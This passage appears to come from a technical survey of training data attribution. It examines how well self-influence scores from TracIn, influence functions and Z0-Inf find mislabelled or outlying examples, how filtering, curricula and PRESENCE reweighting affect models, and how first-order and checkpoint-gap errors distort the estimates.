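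Zheng and Jiang found that many of the examples with the highest influence-function self-influence in two text datasets were unusual but correct. One dataset's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Among the pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, the highest-scoring one has a man playing a keyboard in the first sentence and a man playing the piano in the second. The words "keyboard" and "piano" were matched like this only twice in the training data, so the model had few other examples to learn from.

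Removing examples with high self-influence scores can reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. When Zheng and Jiang deleted the 30% of film-review training examples with the highest scores, test accuracy fell by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 points when they deleted a random 30%.

Ambiguous examples are a harder problem, because annotators make most of their mistakes on them. Li and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images with labels from about 51 people each, and gave every image the label chosen by one random annotator. This made 5.2% of the labels wrong. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on hard images, meaning those where fewer than 90% of the annotators had picked the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. Only about a quarter of the hard images therefore had a wrong label, so even a score that identified hard images perfectly would mostly flag correct labels.

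The same difficulty arises in unlabelled text, where there are no wrong labels. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, took 10,000 web texts in each of three languages and shuffled the words. The shuffled texts had a much higher average self-influence than the originals. So did ordinary English texts from a domain that didn't match the rest of the data. A high score alone therefore can't distinguish shuffled text, which is useless for most purposes, from text in a new domain, which may be what a model lacks.

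### Artificial and natural errors

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, compared artificial errors with real ones in Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, each paired with a Wikipedia passage and a short answer, which may be empty. They fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter language model on the dataset and computed self-influence with influence functions, not TracIn.

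Bejan and colleagues created artificial errors by shuffling the labels of 10% of the examples. The top 20% of the self-influence ranking contained only 29% of the shuffled labels, while the top 30% contained 94%. About 85% of the examples in the top 20% were unshuffled, only slightly less than the 90% in the whole dataset. Bejan and colleagues suggest that other outliers already in the data ranked highest.

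The test on real errors used 205 examples that experts had checked. None of the examples with a wrong label was in the top 20% of the ranking, and most were in the middle and at the bottom. The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation unless very few of the labels were wrong. If 15 wrong labels were spread at random, the probability that none would be in the top 20% is about 3.5%, and with 30 it is about 0.1%.

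The two kinds of error probably differ in how much other examples support them. Shuffling gives a question the answer to an unrelated question, which nothing in the passage supports. A human annotator is more likely to overlook an answer and mark the question as unanswerable. Many other questions correctly have that label, so the model is likely to treat the mistake like an ordinary example.

Natural errors aren't always this hard to find. On Li and colleagues' human-labelled images, TracIn's AUC ranged from 91.8 to 98.7, and the lower end of that range came from datasets with about 40% wrong labels. On food photographs labelled from web searches, the AUC was 85.4 for one model and 88.7 for the other. The failure on Natural Questions may come partly from using only the final model, and partly from the task, where an answer can be any piece of text instead of one of ten classes. Because that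 failure involves one dataset and one scoring method, it doesn't establish that self-influence misses natural errors in general.

The usual test still uses random errors. *Integrated Influence* and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) both used 10% artificial errors, and *f-INE* (2025) used 20% on handwritten digits. Such tests can show that one method ranks outliers better than another. But the percentage of errors a method finds in them doesn't predict the percentage it would find in a real dataset, where the mistakes may resemble each other and unusual but correct examples also score highly.

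How well influence scores separate mislabeled examples from the rest depends on the dataset, even when the errors are artificial. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped labels in two datasets and scored each training example by its influence on misclassified test examples. On handwritten digits, most flipped examples had harmful scores and most others had helpful ones. On chest X-rays, the two groups overlapped more because many unflipped examples also appeared harmful.

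### Deleting the examples with the highest scores

Finding bad examples is only useful if removing them improves the model. Bejan and colleagues filtered four datasets by self-influence, computed with influence functions, and retrained. The noisiest dataset was Paracrawl, with 100 million German-English sentence pairs collected from the web. They measured the trained model's translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. For question answering, they used exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

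| Training data | Test data | Removed | Measure | All data | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl | News translation | 90% | BLEU | 21.36 | 30.45 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 10% | Exact match | 59.05 | 58.49 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 2% | Exact match | 78.08 | 77.49 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 10% | Exact match | 78.08 | 74.64 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | Exact match | 16.06 | 18.96 |
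| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | 5% | Accuracy | 92.61 | 93.15 |

Removing the highest-scoring examples from TriviaQA, a carefully written set of quiz questions, clearly hurt performance. The reported figures also slightly overstate how well filtering works, because they are the best results from three choices of layers.

Filtering helped most when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Bejan and colleagues suggest that training and test data from the same source share the same systematic errors. A model that learns those errors does better on the test, which hides part of the benefit of removing them.

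Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth of Paracrawl differs from deleting a few outliers, because most of the data was noise. The filtering worked partly because the scores came from a model trained on a cleaner dataset. That model had never fitted Paracrawl's bad pairs, so their gradients were still large.

The same filter with TracIn scores reached 27.87 BLEU. This is a weak test of TracIn, because the dataset was so large that the researchers used a single checkpoint and projected each gradient to 30 numbers. That projection gives each score a typical error of about 26%, according to the formula for random projection.

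Tests on human-labelled images also show gains from filtering. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing 5% of the training images to delete. One method deleted the images with the longest gradients, which are also the images with the highest self-influence at one checkpoint. On CIFAR-10N, the human-labelled version of CIFAR-10, this method raised test accuracy from 90.87% to 92.21% with the cleanest labels, and from 82.27% to 82.99% with the noisiest. The second gain is small partly because about 40% of the noisiest labels were wrong. Even if every deleted image was mislabelled, about 37% of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

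Deleting more examples can raise accuracy further on such data. Li and colleagues deleted about 30% of the images in the noisiest CIFAR-10N set. When they deleted the images with the highest final loss, which ranks images about as well as final-model self-influence, 69% of the deleted images were mislabelled and accuracy rose from 72.1% to 81.0%. When they instead deleted the images flagged by their gradient-pattern test, 97.5% were mislabelled and accuracy reached 89.1%. Across all their settings, deleting the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points.

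Better detection doesn't guarantee a better model, though. In a small experiment with 250 artificial data points, Chhabra and colleagues used gradient length to identify mislabelled points and classified 98% of the points correctly. Deleting the flagged points and retraining reduced test accuracy from 90% to 87%. Another method, which looked for isolated gradients instead of long ones, classified 96% of the points correctly and raised test accuracy to 96%.

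### A curriculum instead of a cut-off

It was best to delete 90% of Paracrawl but none of TriviaQA, and finding the best amount takes repeated training runs. Bejan and colleagues therefore tried a curriculum, which controls what data the model sees and when. They ranked the examples by self-influence, split them into equal buckets, usually 10 or 25, and used a bandit algorithm to choose between the buckets during training.

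The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to divide the available plays between trying different machines and using the best one found so far. In the curriculum, each bucket is a machine, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It picks a bucket at random, using its current probability for each bucket.
2. The model trains on a random batch from that bucket.
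3. The algorithm calculates a reward. One version is the relative drop in loss, 1 − (loss after the step)/(loss before it). The other is the cosine between the batch's gradient and the gradient of a batch from a separate development set.
4. It updates the probabilities to favour buckets that have given high rewards.

The curriculum never permanently removes an example, because every bucket keeps some chance of being picked. With 25 buckets, it reached 31.38 BLEU on Paracrawl using influence functions and 29.33 using TracIn, both higher than filtering achieved with the same self-influence scores. Filtering was ahead early in training, while the curriculum algorithm was still learning which buckets were useful. On Natural Questions, the curriculum with ten buckets raised exact match from 59.05 to 59.72, whereas filtering had lowered it. On TriviaQA, the curriculum made almost no difference.

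The algorithm's choices are direct evidence about whether high-scoring examples are bad. On Paracrawl, it soon stopped using the top 92% of the ranking. On Natural Questions, it used the highest bucket early in training and then stopped. But on the Wikipedia comments, where the task was to detect toxic language, it used the highest bucket heavily throughout training. The F1 score, which combines how many of the toxic comments the model finds with how often the comments it flags are toxic, still rose from 67.37 to 70.56. With 25 buckets instead of 10, the score rose only to 67.58, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

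The researchers also made buckets from simpler signs of difficulty, such as passage length or how rare its words were, to check whether any flexible schedule would have worked. None of these clearly improved on ordinary training, so self-influence added some information, although the gain on Natural Questions was less than one point.

### Reweighting pre-training data

Thakkar and colleagues applied self-influence to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. They first tested plain filtering, using a multilingual model they had trained, mT5-base, to score a large pool of web text and then training a new model on the texts with the lowest scores. Accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, rose from 69.98% to 71.22%. When they instead removed the texts with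 the lowest scores, it fell to 68.64%. Both results fit the outlier argument.

This procedure requires pre-training two models, so the researchers developed PRESENCE, which adjusts the weight of the data during a single run. It divides each batch into a few smaller groups, called microbatches, and computes the squared gradient length of each. After rescaling these numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it gives microbatch i, with score sᵢ, the weight

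wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ), summed over the microbatches j in the batch

For the first 100,000 steps of a million-step run, τ is 1, which gives more weight to high scores. After that, τ is −1, which gives more weight to low scores. Two microbatches with scores of 1 and −1 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12 in the first stage, and the reverse in the second. The idea is that a large gradient early in training usually means the text is new to the model, whereas later it is more likely to mean noise.

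The score of a microbatch isn't the average self-influence of its texts. With m texts, the squared length of their average gradient is

(1/m²) · (Σ ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ gᵢ · gⱼ), where the second sum is over all pairs with i ≠ j

Each mT5-base microbatch had 128 texts, which gives 128 self-influence terms and 16,256 dot products between different texts. A microbatch can therefore score high because its texts push the model in the same direction, even if none of them is an outlier.

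After a million steps, PRESENCE improved mT5-base on all five of the researchers' tests, in some cases by less than a point. The gains for the larger model, mT5-large, look much bigger. With fine-tuning only on English, PRESENCE raised its score on XQuAD, a question-answering test, from 64.15 to 77.78. But without PRESENCE, mT5-large did worse than the smaller mT5-base, which scored 72.92. The larger model's ordinary training run had evidently gone badly, and much of the gain may be a recovery from that.

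Shorter runs of 200,000 steps tested whether the order of the two stages matters. On XNLI, with fine-tuning data in all the test languages, ordinary training reached 76.76% and PRESENCE reached 79.48%. Favouring high-scoring texts throughout gave 78.80%, favouring low-scoring texts throughout gave 79.06%, and reversing the two stages gave 78.96%. Most of the improvement appeared whichever texts received more weight, so it can't be due mainly to giving bad texts less weight. Ordinary training did better than PRESENCE on some other tests, and PRESENCE made training take 30% longer.

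Two later studies of pre-training replace self-influence with measures that take the gradient's direction into account. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) object that self-influence measures only the size of an example's gradient. They scored each text by its average gradient similarity to the rest of the training data, which is high for typical texts and low for outliers. They trained small language models on 10 million words in various orders based on this score. The best order raised average test accuracy from 51.2% to 59.2% for one type of model, but neither starting with typical texts nor with outliers was consistently better.

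Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure how far each text's update moves a model towards its final parameters. If u is the update from one text, d is the remaining path to the final parameters, and the updates in a batch are at right angles to each other, the text's contribution is

2u · d − ‖u‖²

The second term is the step size times the text's self-influence at that step. It lowers the text's score, so noisy texts with long gradients score lower unless those gradients also point in the right direction. The gradients of hard-to-predict texts often did. In the middle of training a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the hardest fifth of texts made up about 25% of the total contribution, after rescaling, while the easiest fifth made up about 15%.

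### Stability across runs and model sizes

Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the random seed or the size of the model. If the self-influence ranking changes a lot with either, it must reflect more than wrong labels. Bejan and colleagues trained pairs of models and compared their rankings. In the first four rows of the table, the two models differ in batch size, data order and initial parameters. In the last two, they differ only in size or in the attention mechanism, which determines how the model combines information from different parts of the text. The overlap is the percentage of examples in one model's top tenth that are also in the other's. Unrelated rankings would have an overlap of about 10%.

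| Data and difference | Scores | Spearman, first layers | Spearman, last layers | Overlap, first layers | Overlap, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, new run | TracIn | 0.94 | 0.95 | 80% | 87% |
| Natural Questions, new run | Influence functions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 78% | 88% |
| Paracrawl, new run | TracIn | 0.87 | 0.90 | 63% | 65% |
| Paracrawl, new run | Influence functions | 0.73 | 0.73 | 41% | 51% |
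| Natural Questions, 220M and 770M parameters | Influence functions | 0.63 | 0.43 | 68% | 42% |
| Natural Questions, different attention | Influence functions | 0.59 | 0.29 | 61% | 42% |

Self-influence rankings were far more stable across runs than influence between different examples. An earlier study of influence functions by Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard had found correlations below 0.07 across runs for influence between different examples. Self-influence is probably more stable partly because it adds up only positive terms. The dot product of two different examples' gradients is often close to zero, so a small change in either gradient can reverse its sign.

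A ranking can be stable without measuring quality. For example, sorting texts by length would give the same ranking in every run. Reducing the effect of randomness also did little to improve the detection of mislabeled examples in *f-INE*, which scores examples with a statistical test that allows for differences between training runs. On handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, it found on average only 0.05% more of the mislabeled examples than TracIn.

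Changing the model altered the rankings more than changing the run did. On Natural Questions, the last layers gave the most stable influence-function rankings across runs but the least stable across model sizes. The rankings became less similar as the models' answers did. Bejan and colleagues found that only one of the two models answered correctly on 8.6% of test questions for two runs of the same model, 12.8% for the two sizes and 13.5% for the two attention mechanisms.

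This is a problem for anyone who scores data with a small model to save compute. If they delete the tenth of examples that score highest on the small model and then train a larger one, 32% to 58% of the deleted examples would not have been in the larger model's top tenth, based on the overlaps measured between the two sizes.

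## When a gradient misjudges the change in loss

A self-influence ranking can help clean data even if its scores are poor estimates of the changes in loss. The estimates can go wrong in two ways. The gradient changes as the parameters move, so a gradient taken at the start of a training step misjudges the total change in loss over that step. This one-step error affects every TracIn score. TracInCP adds a checkpoint-gap error, because it takes its gradients from a checkpoint that may be thousands of steps from those that used the example. An experiment can show that one of these errors is small without testing the other.

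### The second-order term

Suppose that a step of size η uses only the training example z. Let g be the gradient of z and g′ the gradient of the query, both at the start of the step, and let H′ be the Hessian of the query's loss at that point. The query's loss then falls by

η g′ · g − ½η² gᵀH′g + smaller terms

TracIn estimates the change in loss using only the first-order term of its Taylor expansion. The true drop in the query's loss is smaller than this estimate if the loss curves upwards along the step, as it does near a minimum, and larger if it curves downwards.

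For self-influence, both gradients are g and the Hessian H belongs to the example's own loss. Without the smaller terms, the drop is

η‖g‖² · (1 − ηκ/2), where κ = gᵀHg / ‖g‖²

The number κ is the curvature of the example's loss in the direction of its gradient. Two examples with gradients of equal length get the same TracIn score for the step, but their losses drop by different amounts if their curvatures differ.

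The formula is exact for the loss ½aw², which has one parameter w and the same curvature a everywhere. The gradient is aw, so a step moves w to (1 − ηa)w. The loss falls by ½aw² − ½a(1 − ηa)²w², which simplifies to ηa²w²(1 − ηa/2). The TracIn value is ηa²w².

| η × a | w after the step | True drop ÷ TracIn value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9w | 0.95 | TracIn is about 5% too high |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | TracIn is twice the true drop |
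| 2 | −w | 0 | The loss stays the same, but TracIn is positive |
| 3 | −2w | −0.5 | The loss rises, but TracIn is positive |

Products as large as 2 occur in neural networks. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) explains that the largest curvature of the average training loss typically rises during full-batch gradient descent until it reaches 2/η, then oscillates around that value. The effect on one example depends on how much of its gradient lies in such a high-curvature direction. If 10% of the gradient's squared length lies in a direction where the product is 2, and the rest in directions where it is 0.1, then ηκ is 0.29 and TracIn is about 17% too high.

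In a minibatch of b examples, each example supplies 1/b of the step, so the correction for its own gradient shrinks from ηκ/2 to ηκ/(2b), which is negligible in a large batch. But the second-order term also contains products between different examples' gradients, and these can make the error large again. If all b examples are identical, the true drop in loss is again 1 − ηκ/2 times the TracIn value.

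For two different examples, the approximation can get the sign wrong. If the curvature of the query's loss is at most L in absolute value, the discarded part is at most ½Lη²‖g‖² in absolute value. TracIn then has the right sign whenever the absolute value of the cosine between the two gradients is above ηL‖g‖/(2‖g′‖). With ηL = 0.1 and gradients of equal length, that means a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05. Many pairs fall short of that. The average cosine between two news articles in the first layer of Yeh and colleagues' classifier was 0.035. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) advises caution with predictions near zero, because a small error can reverse their sign. For self-influence, the cosine is always 1, so the sign is right as long as ηL is below 2.

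### How large the one-step error is in practice

Pruthi and colleagues measured the one-step error on their digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 random test images, they compared the actual loss change at each training step with the total first-order estimate for the minibatch. The Pearson correlation was 0.978.

This test was easier because the researchers had chosen lower learning rates, which make the first-order approximation more accurate. They had chosen them, along with larger batches, because the model sometimes failed to converge and its influence scores were noisy. A correlation would also be the same if every estimate were too high by the same factor.

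Wang and colleagues measured the error directly. In their experiments, the first-order estimate of the loss change in one update was generally within 10% of the true value, and the second-order estimate within 4%.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, tested language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. They measured the loss on individual tokens at many points along the next parameter update and compared the actual change with the first-order estimate, which uses the slope at the start of the update. The correlation was close to 1.0 only after "loss deceleration", an abrupt slowdown in learning that came after about 4,600 to 6,000 steps. The loss curved most sharply before the slowdown, when it was also falling fastest. Much of an example's self-influence may therefore come from the period when the first-order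 estimate is least reliable.

The test used the update that the optimizer actually made, so it covers only errors from the curvature of the loss. TracIn can also be wrong if the optimizer doesn't follow the plain gradient, as a later section explains.

Small errors on individual tokens can also add up to a large error relative to the net change in loss. Mircea and colleagues found that, after the slowdown, decreases in loss on some tokens nearly cancelled increases on others, leaving a net change of about 5% of the average size of an individual change. Suppose that average size is 1, the net drop is 0.05, and upward curvature takes 0.01 off every token's drop. The first-order estimate of the net drop is then 0.06, which is 20% too high, although the error on each token is only about 1% of a typical change. The curvature errors don't cancel as the changes do, because they all have the same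 sign.

The evidence for still larger models is indirect. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) studied models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in post-training, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to instructions or tasks. They ignored the second-order term and predicted that the best learning rate would be proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of layers being trained. Their experiments roughly matched this prediction with weights stored as 32-bit numbers.

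When the software instead applied the updates directly to 16-bit weights, the best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/√k. Rounding cancels many small updates at this precision, so the weights make only part of the step the optimizer calculated. Halving the learning rate cuts the loss drop per step to about a quarter, because each update is half as large and about half as many survive rounding. TracIn calculates its scores as if the whole step took place, so they would be too high for such a run even if the loss had no curvature.

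### One gradient for thousands of steps

Even a perfect one-step estimate needs the gradients from that step, but TracInCP computes gradients only at checkpoints. In Pruthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a batch held 1,000 of the 50,000 images, so an epoch took 50 steps. Checkpoints were 30 epochs, or 1,500 steps, apart. Each image was used in only 30 of those steps, and other images determined the parameter updates in the remaining 1,470.

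*Simfluence* (2023) calls each TracInCP term a "hypothetical loss reduction", because training probably used a different example at the checkpoint. When computing their scores on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Nishida and colleagues similarly treat every text between two checkpoints as if the model had processed it at the earlier one.

This error can be much larger than the one-step error. For example, suppose 20 training examples and the query all have the loss ½w². Training starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.1 and uses each example once between two checkpoints. Each of the 20 steps multiplies w by 0.9, so w ends at 0.122. The table compares five estimates of the total drop in the query's loss.

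| Method | Total drop | Compared with the exact drop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.493 | – |
| TracIn, with gradients from every step | 0.519 | 5% too high |
| First checkpoint's gradient × actual movement | 0.878 | 78% too high |
| Last checkpoint's gradient × actual movement | 0.107 | 78% too low |
| TracInCP at the first checkpoint | 2.000 | About four times too high |
| TracInCP at the last checkpoint | 0.030 | 94% too low |

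The 5% is the one-step error. The much larger errors below it arise because the gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.122 between the checkpoints. Multiplying the actual movement by a checkpoint's gradient holds only the query's gradient constant. TracInCP also holds the training examples' gradients constant, so its total is further off.

Here the gap wouldn't affect the ranking, because all 20 training examples would still get equal scores. In a real network, the model learns examples at different times, and gradients change direction as well as length. Two examples that looked unrelated at one checkpoint may have had strongly opposed gradients a few hundred steps earlier.

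If researchers know the queries in advance, they can avoid the checkpoint gap by calculating scores during training, as Wang and colleagues do. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train two language models together. The first writes questions, and the second learns to answer them. An influence score rewards the first for questions whose training updates should help the second on a set of target problems. Using the second model's current parameters to calculate the score removes the checkpoint gap but not the one-step error. The score is also a cosine, so it doesn't estimate the size of the improvement.

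### Does the approximation get worse in larger models?

In *Z0-Inf*, Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar (2025) argue that gradients can give poor estimates of the change in loss. For consecutive checkpoints from several models, they estimated the change in an example's loss by multiplying its gradient at the first checkpoint by the change in the parameters between the two. They measured the Spearman correlation between these estimates and the actual loss changes, and found that it fell as the models became larger and more complex.

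They introduce the approximation for a single step of gradient descent, but their test measures its error over a whole interval between checkpoints, so the result doesn't contradict the small one-step errors in other studies. The test also covers only part of what TracInCP assumes. It uses the parameters' actual movement, like the two "actual movement" rows in the table, whereas TracInCP estimates that movement from gradients at the checkpoint.

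The models differed in more than their number of parameters. The experiments ranged from a linear classifier and small image networks, trained from scratch, to a fine-tuned language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks, learning rates and number of steps per epoch also differed. Isolating the effect of size would require training models of several sizes on the same data and comparing them over equally long intervals.

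Several later papers report small errors in large models, but under more favourable conditions than an epoch of training. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, found average errors of 0.43% to 2.40% on four kinds of task, using models with up to 34 billion parameters. Their approximation predicts a model's outputs near its pretrained parameters, not the change in loss between training checkpoints, and the loss can be curved even when the outputs are nearly linear.

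*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) compared first-order and second-order estimates of the change in loss for a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. Their average cosine similarity was 0.9999, assuming the table's two column headings are swapped, as the paper's text suggests. The checkpoints were at most 20 steps apart, and the learning rate was very low, at 0.00001. The second-order term was itself approximated using an assumption about curvature that the researchers considered unlikely to be correct. Close agreement between the two estimates also doesn't show that either matches the actual change in loss.

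Meterez and colleagues tested much longer intervals. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint they trained again for up to a tenth of the run, replacing the real loss with one of two approximations. The first makes the model's outputs a linear function of the parameters but keeps the usual cross-entropy loss. The second also replaces the loss with a quadratic. The table shows how long each approximation predicted the drop in loss to within 10%, for batches of 64 sequences. Durations are percentages of the full run, with a maximum of 10, or about 4,600 steps.

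| Training completed at the checkpoint | Linear outputs | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 8.4 |

Late in training, an approximation from one checkpoint could stay accurate for thousands of steps. This may be partly because the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak, which made the steps shorter. But both approximations keep some curvature, so their gradients change as the parameters move. TracInCP uses one fixed gradient, and the approximations' success doesn't show that a fixed gradient would work. The failures early in training are more informative, since a fixed gradient is unlikely to succeed where a quadratic fails.

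Gradients estimate the change in loss over a single step well in most of the models that researchers have tested. Over an epoch, the error depends on how far the parameters move and how early in training the epoch falls. Nobody has yet separated these effects from the effect of model size, so the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that gradients become unreliable in large models.

### Z0-Inf: loss changes in place of gradients

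Kokhlikyan and colleagues' remedy is to measure how the loss changed between checkpoints and work backwards to a substitute for the gradient. They call the method "zeroth-order" because it needs only values of the loss, with no derivatives. For a training example and a query, it works as follows:

1. For checkpoint cᵢ, choose a nearby checkpoint cⱼ. Let d = cⱼ − cᵢ be the movement of the parameters, and let Δ be the change in an example's loss between the two.
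2. Find a vector whose dot product with d is Δ. The method uses Δ · d/‖d‖², the finite-difference gradient.
3. Repeat this for several nearby checkpoints and average the vectors. The experiments used the four closest checkpoints.
4. Do the same for the other example, and take the dot product of the two averages.
5. Add up the dot products over all the checkpoints.

Computing the losses takes 80% to 90% of the running time. A developer can record the losses on the training examples during training and reuse them for every query. The dot products between checkpoints are also the same for every pair of examples, so the software calculates them once. For fine-tuned language models, the method cut time and memory by about a factor of ten. It also works for measures that have no gradient, such as whether an answer is right or wrong.

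Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe the finite-difference gradient as a better approximation to the loss change than the real gradient. With a single pair of checkpoints, it matches the loss change exactly, but only because step 2 defines it that way. The dot product of Δ · d/‖d‖² with d is always Δ. Step 2 is one equation with as many unknowns as the model has parameters, so countless other vectors also satisfy it, and the formula gives the shortest. A real gradient is computed without the later loss, so comparing its prediction with the actual loss change does test its accuracy.

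The averaged vector is no longer guaranteed to fit the loss changes. If the movements to the four nearby checkpoints were at right angles to each other, it would predict only a quarter of each loss change.

The scores between different examples have a more serious weakness. With only one neighbouring checkpoint, both finite-difference gradients are multiples of the same vector d, and their dot product is

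(loss change on the training example) × (loss change on the query) / ‖d‖²

If the loss on a cat photograph falls by 0.6 and the loss on a lorry photograph falls by 0.4, with ‖d‖² = 4, their score is 0.06. The cat is a proponent of the lorry only because both losses fell in the same interval. Any other training example whose loss fell by 0.6 would get the same score. With four neighbours, the method describes each example by four loss changes at each checkpoint. These give more ways to tell examples apart, but still no information about movements that the parameters didn't make.

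The method also can't separate the effect of training on one example from the effect of the other training steps. The change in loss between two checkpoints reflects every step in between, while TracIn is meant to isolate the effect of the steps that used a particular example.

Other methods that avoid computing a gradient for every training example estimate different quantities, as *ZOIF* (2026) points out. *ZOIF* approximates an influence function by making small, deliberate changes to the parameters. For a training example z, a small number ε and a direction v, the difference in loss (ℓ(w + εv, z) − ℓ(w, z))/ε approximates the dot product of v with the gradient of the loss on z at w. If v is the query's gradient, this gives the TracIn score at that checkpoint, apart from the step size, without computing the training example's gradient. Z0-Inf uses the differences in loss between checkpoints,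 where the parameters have moved much further, so it measures an average change that may be far from the slope at either checkpoint.

### Loss variance as a self-influence score

For self-influence, Kokhlikyan and colleagues simplify the method further, until the parameters drop out altogether. The Z0-Inf self-influence score is the sum of the squared lengths of the averaged vectors. Their argument limits this sum in five steps:

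1. With one neighbouring checkpoint, the squared length is Δ²/‖d‖².
2. With several neighbours, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the squared length to the sum of the Δ² terms times the sum of the 1/‖d‖² terms.
3. Including every other checkpoint in both sums can only raise the limit.
4. The distances between checkpoints are the same for every example, so a constant c can stand in for the second sum. To keep the limit valid, c has to be the largest value of that sum at any checkpoint.
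5. Adding up over T checkpoints gives c times the sum of all squared differences between the example's losses, which equals 2cT² times their variance.

The score is the variance of an example's loss across checkpoints. It omits 2cT², which is the same for every example. An example with losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 at four checkpoints has a score of 1.145, while one with losses of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has a score of 0.0125.

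The argument proves only an upper limit, so a low loss variance guarantees a low Z0-Inf score, but a high variance doesn't guarantee a high one. The limit also applies to finite-difference gradients, not real ones, so TracIn self-influence can be high even when the loss variance is zero. This happens when a model never learns an example, because the example's loss and gradient both stay large.

The variance also doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints. An example whose loss rises from 0.3 to 3.0 scores the same as one whose loss falls from 3.0 to 0.3, although the model forgot the first and learned the second. A typical photograph can also have a high variance because training on similar photographs lowered its loss, even if the training steps on the photograph itself contributed little.

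### The comparison with retraining

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the scores with subsample-and-retrain. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B 100 times each on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and Dolly (instructions with responses), using a random 70% of the dataset's examples each time. Then they calculated how well each method's ranking agreed with the ranking from these runs.

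For self-influence, Z0-Inf and loss variance agreed with retraining better than TracIn did on all three datasets, and took less time. LoGra, an influence-function method that compresses the gradients, had almost no correlation with retraining. On the linear model and the image classifiers, the zeroth-order methods had no clear advantage over TracIn and LoGra.

The result for language models supports loss variance as a practical score, but the test was unfavorable to TracIn. The researchers used only the last layer's parameters for both TracIn and Z0-Inf, because gradients for the whole model would have taken too much computation. They considered this a fair comparison, but Vitel and Chhabra found that the output layer was usually among the worst choices for TracIn in language models. The restriction affects Z0-Inf much less because its loss changes still come from the whole model, and the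 choice of layer affects only the directions and distances. Loss variance doesn't use the parameters at all. The experiment therefore can't show how much of TracIn's disadvantage came from the first-order approximation and how much from the missing layers.

Loss variance probably suits this kind of fine-tuning especially well. A pretrained model has already learned most of what the examples have in common, so a large drop in one example's loss over 10 to 15 epochs is likely to mean that the model memorised it. A model trained without that example wouldn't get the same drop, and retraining measures this difference. When a network is trained from scratch, more of the drop comes from patterns that many examples share, and loss variance doesn't separate this from memorisation. Loss variance and retraining also both give low scores to examples that the model never learns, whereas TracIn would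 give them high scores.

For influence between different examples, all the methods agreed with retraining much less. Z0-Inf did better than TracIn on MATH-500 and Dolly, and slightly worse on GSM8K. Each method did better in some individual cases. For a GSM8K test problem about cupcakes, the most influential training problem as measured by retraining was one about buying paper plates that had the same structure. TracIn also ranked it first, but Z0-Inf ranked it 35th. In Dolly, a test question about chess openings also appeared word for word in the training data. Z0-Inf ranked that copy fourth, and TracIn ranked it 26th.

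With the linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions for whole subsets of the training data, the results were close to zero:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.020 | 0.0003 |
| Z0-Inf | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| LoGra | 0.026 | −0.003 |

None of the three methods usefully predicted how a model trained on a different subset would perform. Kokhlikyan and colleagues read the GSM8K column as a sign that Z0-Inf does better as models grow, but a correlation of 0.009 is too small to be useful. They also call the measure noisy and say that such results generally lack statistical significance.

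### Why self-influence matches retraining better

Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that self-influence avoids interactions between examples. If an example has high self-influence because it is an outlier or has a wrong label, the model can't learn to predict it from the rest of the training set. Removing the example therefore has a large effect, consistent with its high score. An example's effect on a different query is easier to replace, because similar examples often remain in the training set.

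One criticism of gradient-based scores is that they are higher for examples that look alike. In a linear model, the gradient is the prediction error times the input, so two similar inputs tend to have a large dot product whether or not the training set contains others like them. When influence is measured by retraining, a similar example has high influence only if it is hard to replace.

This explanation fits isolated outliers but not duplicates. Each duplicate can have high self-influence even though removing just one changes little, as with the two mislabelled copies.

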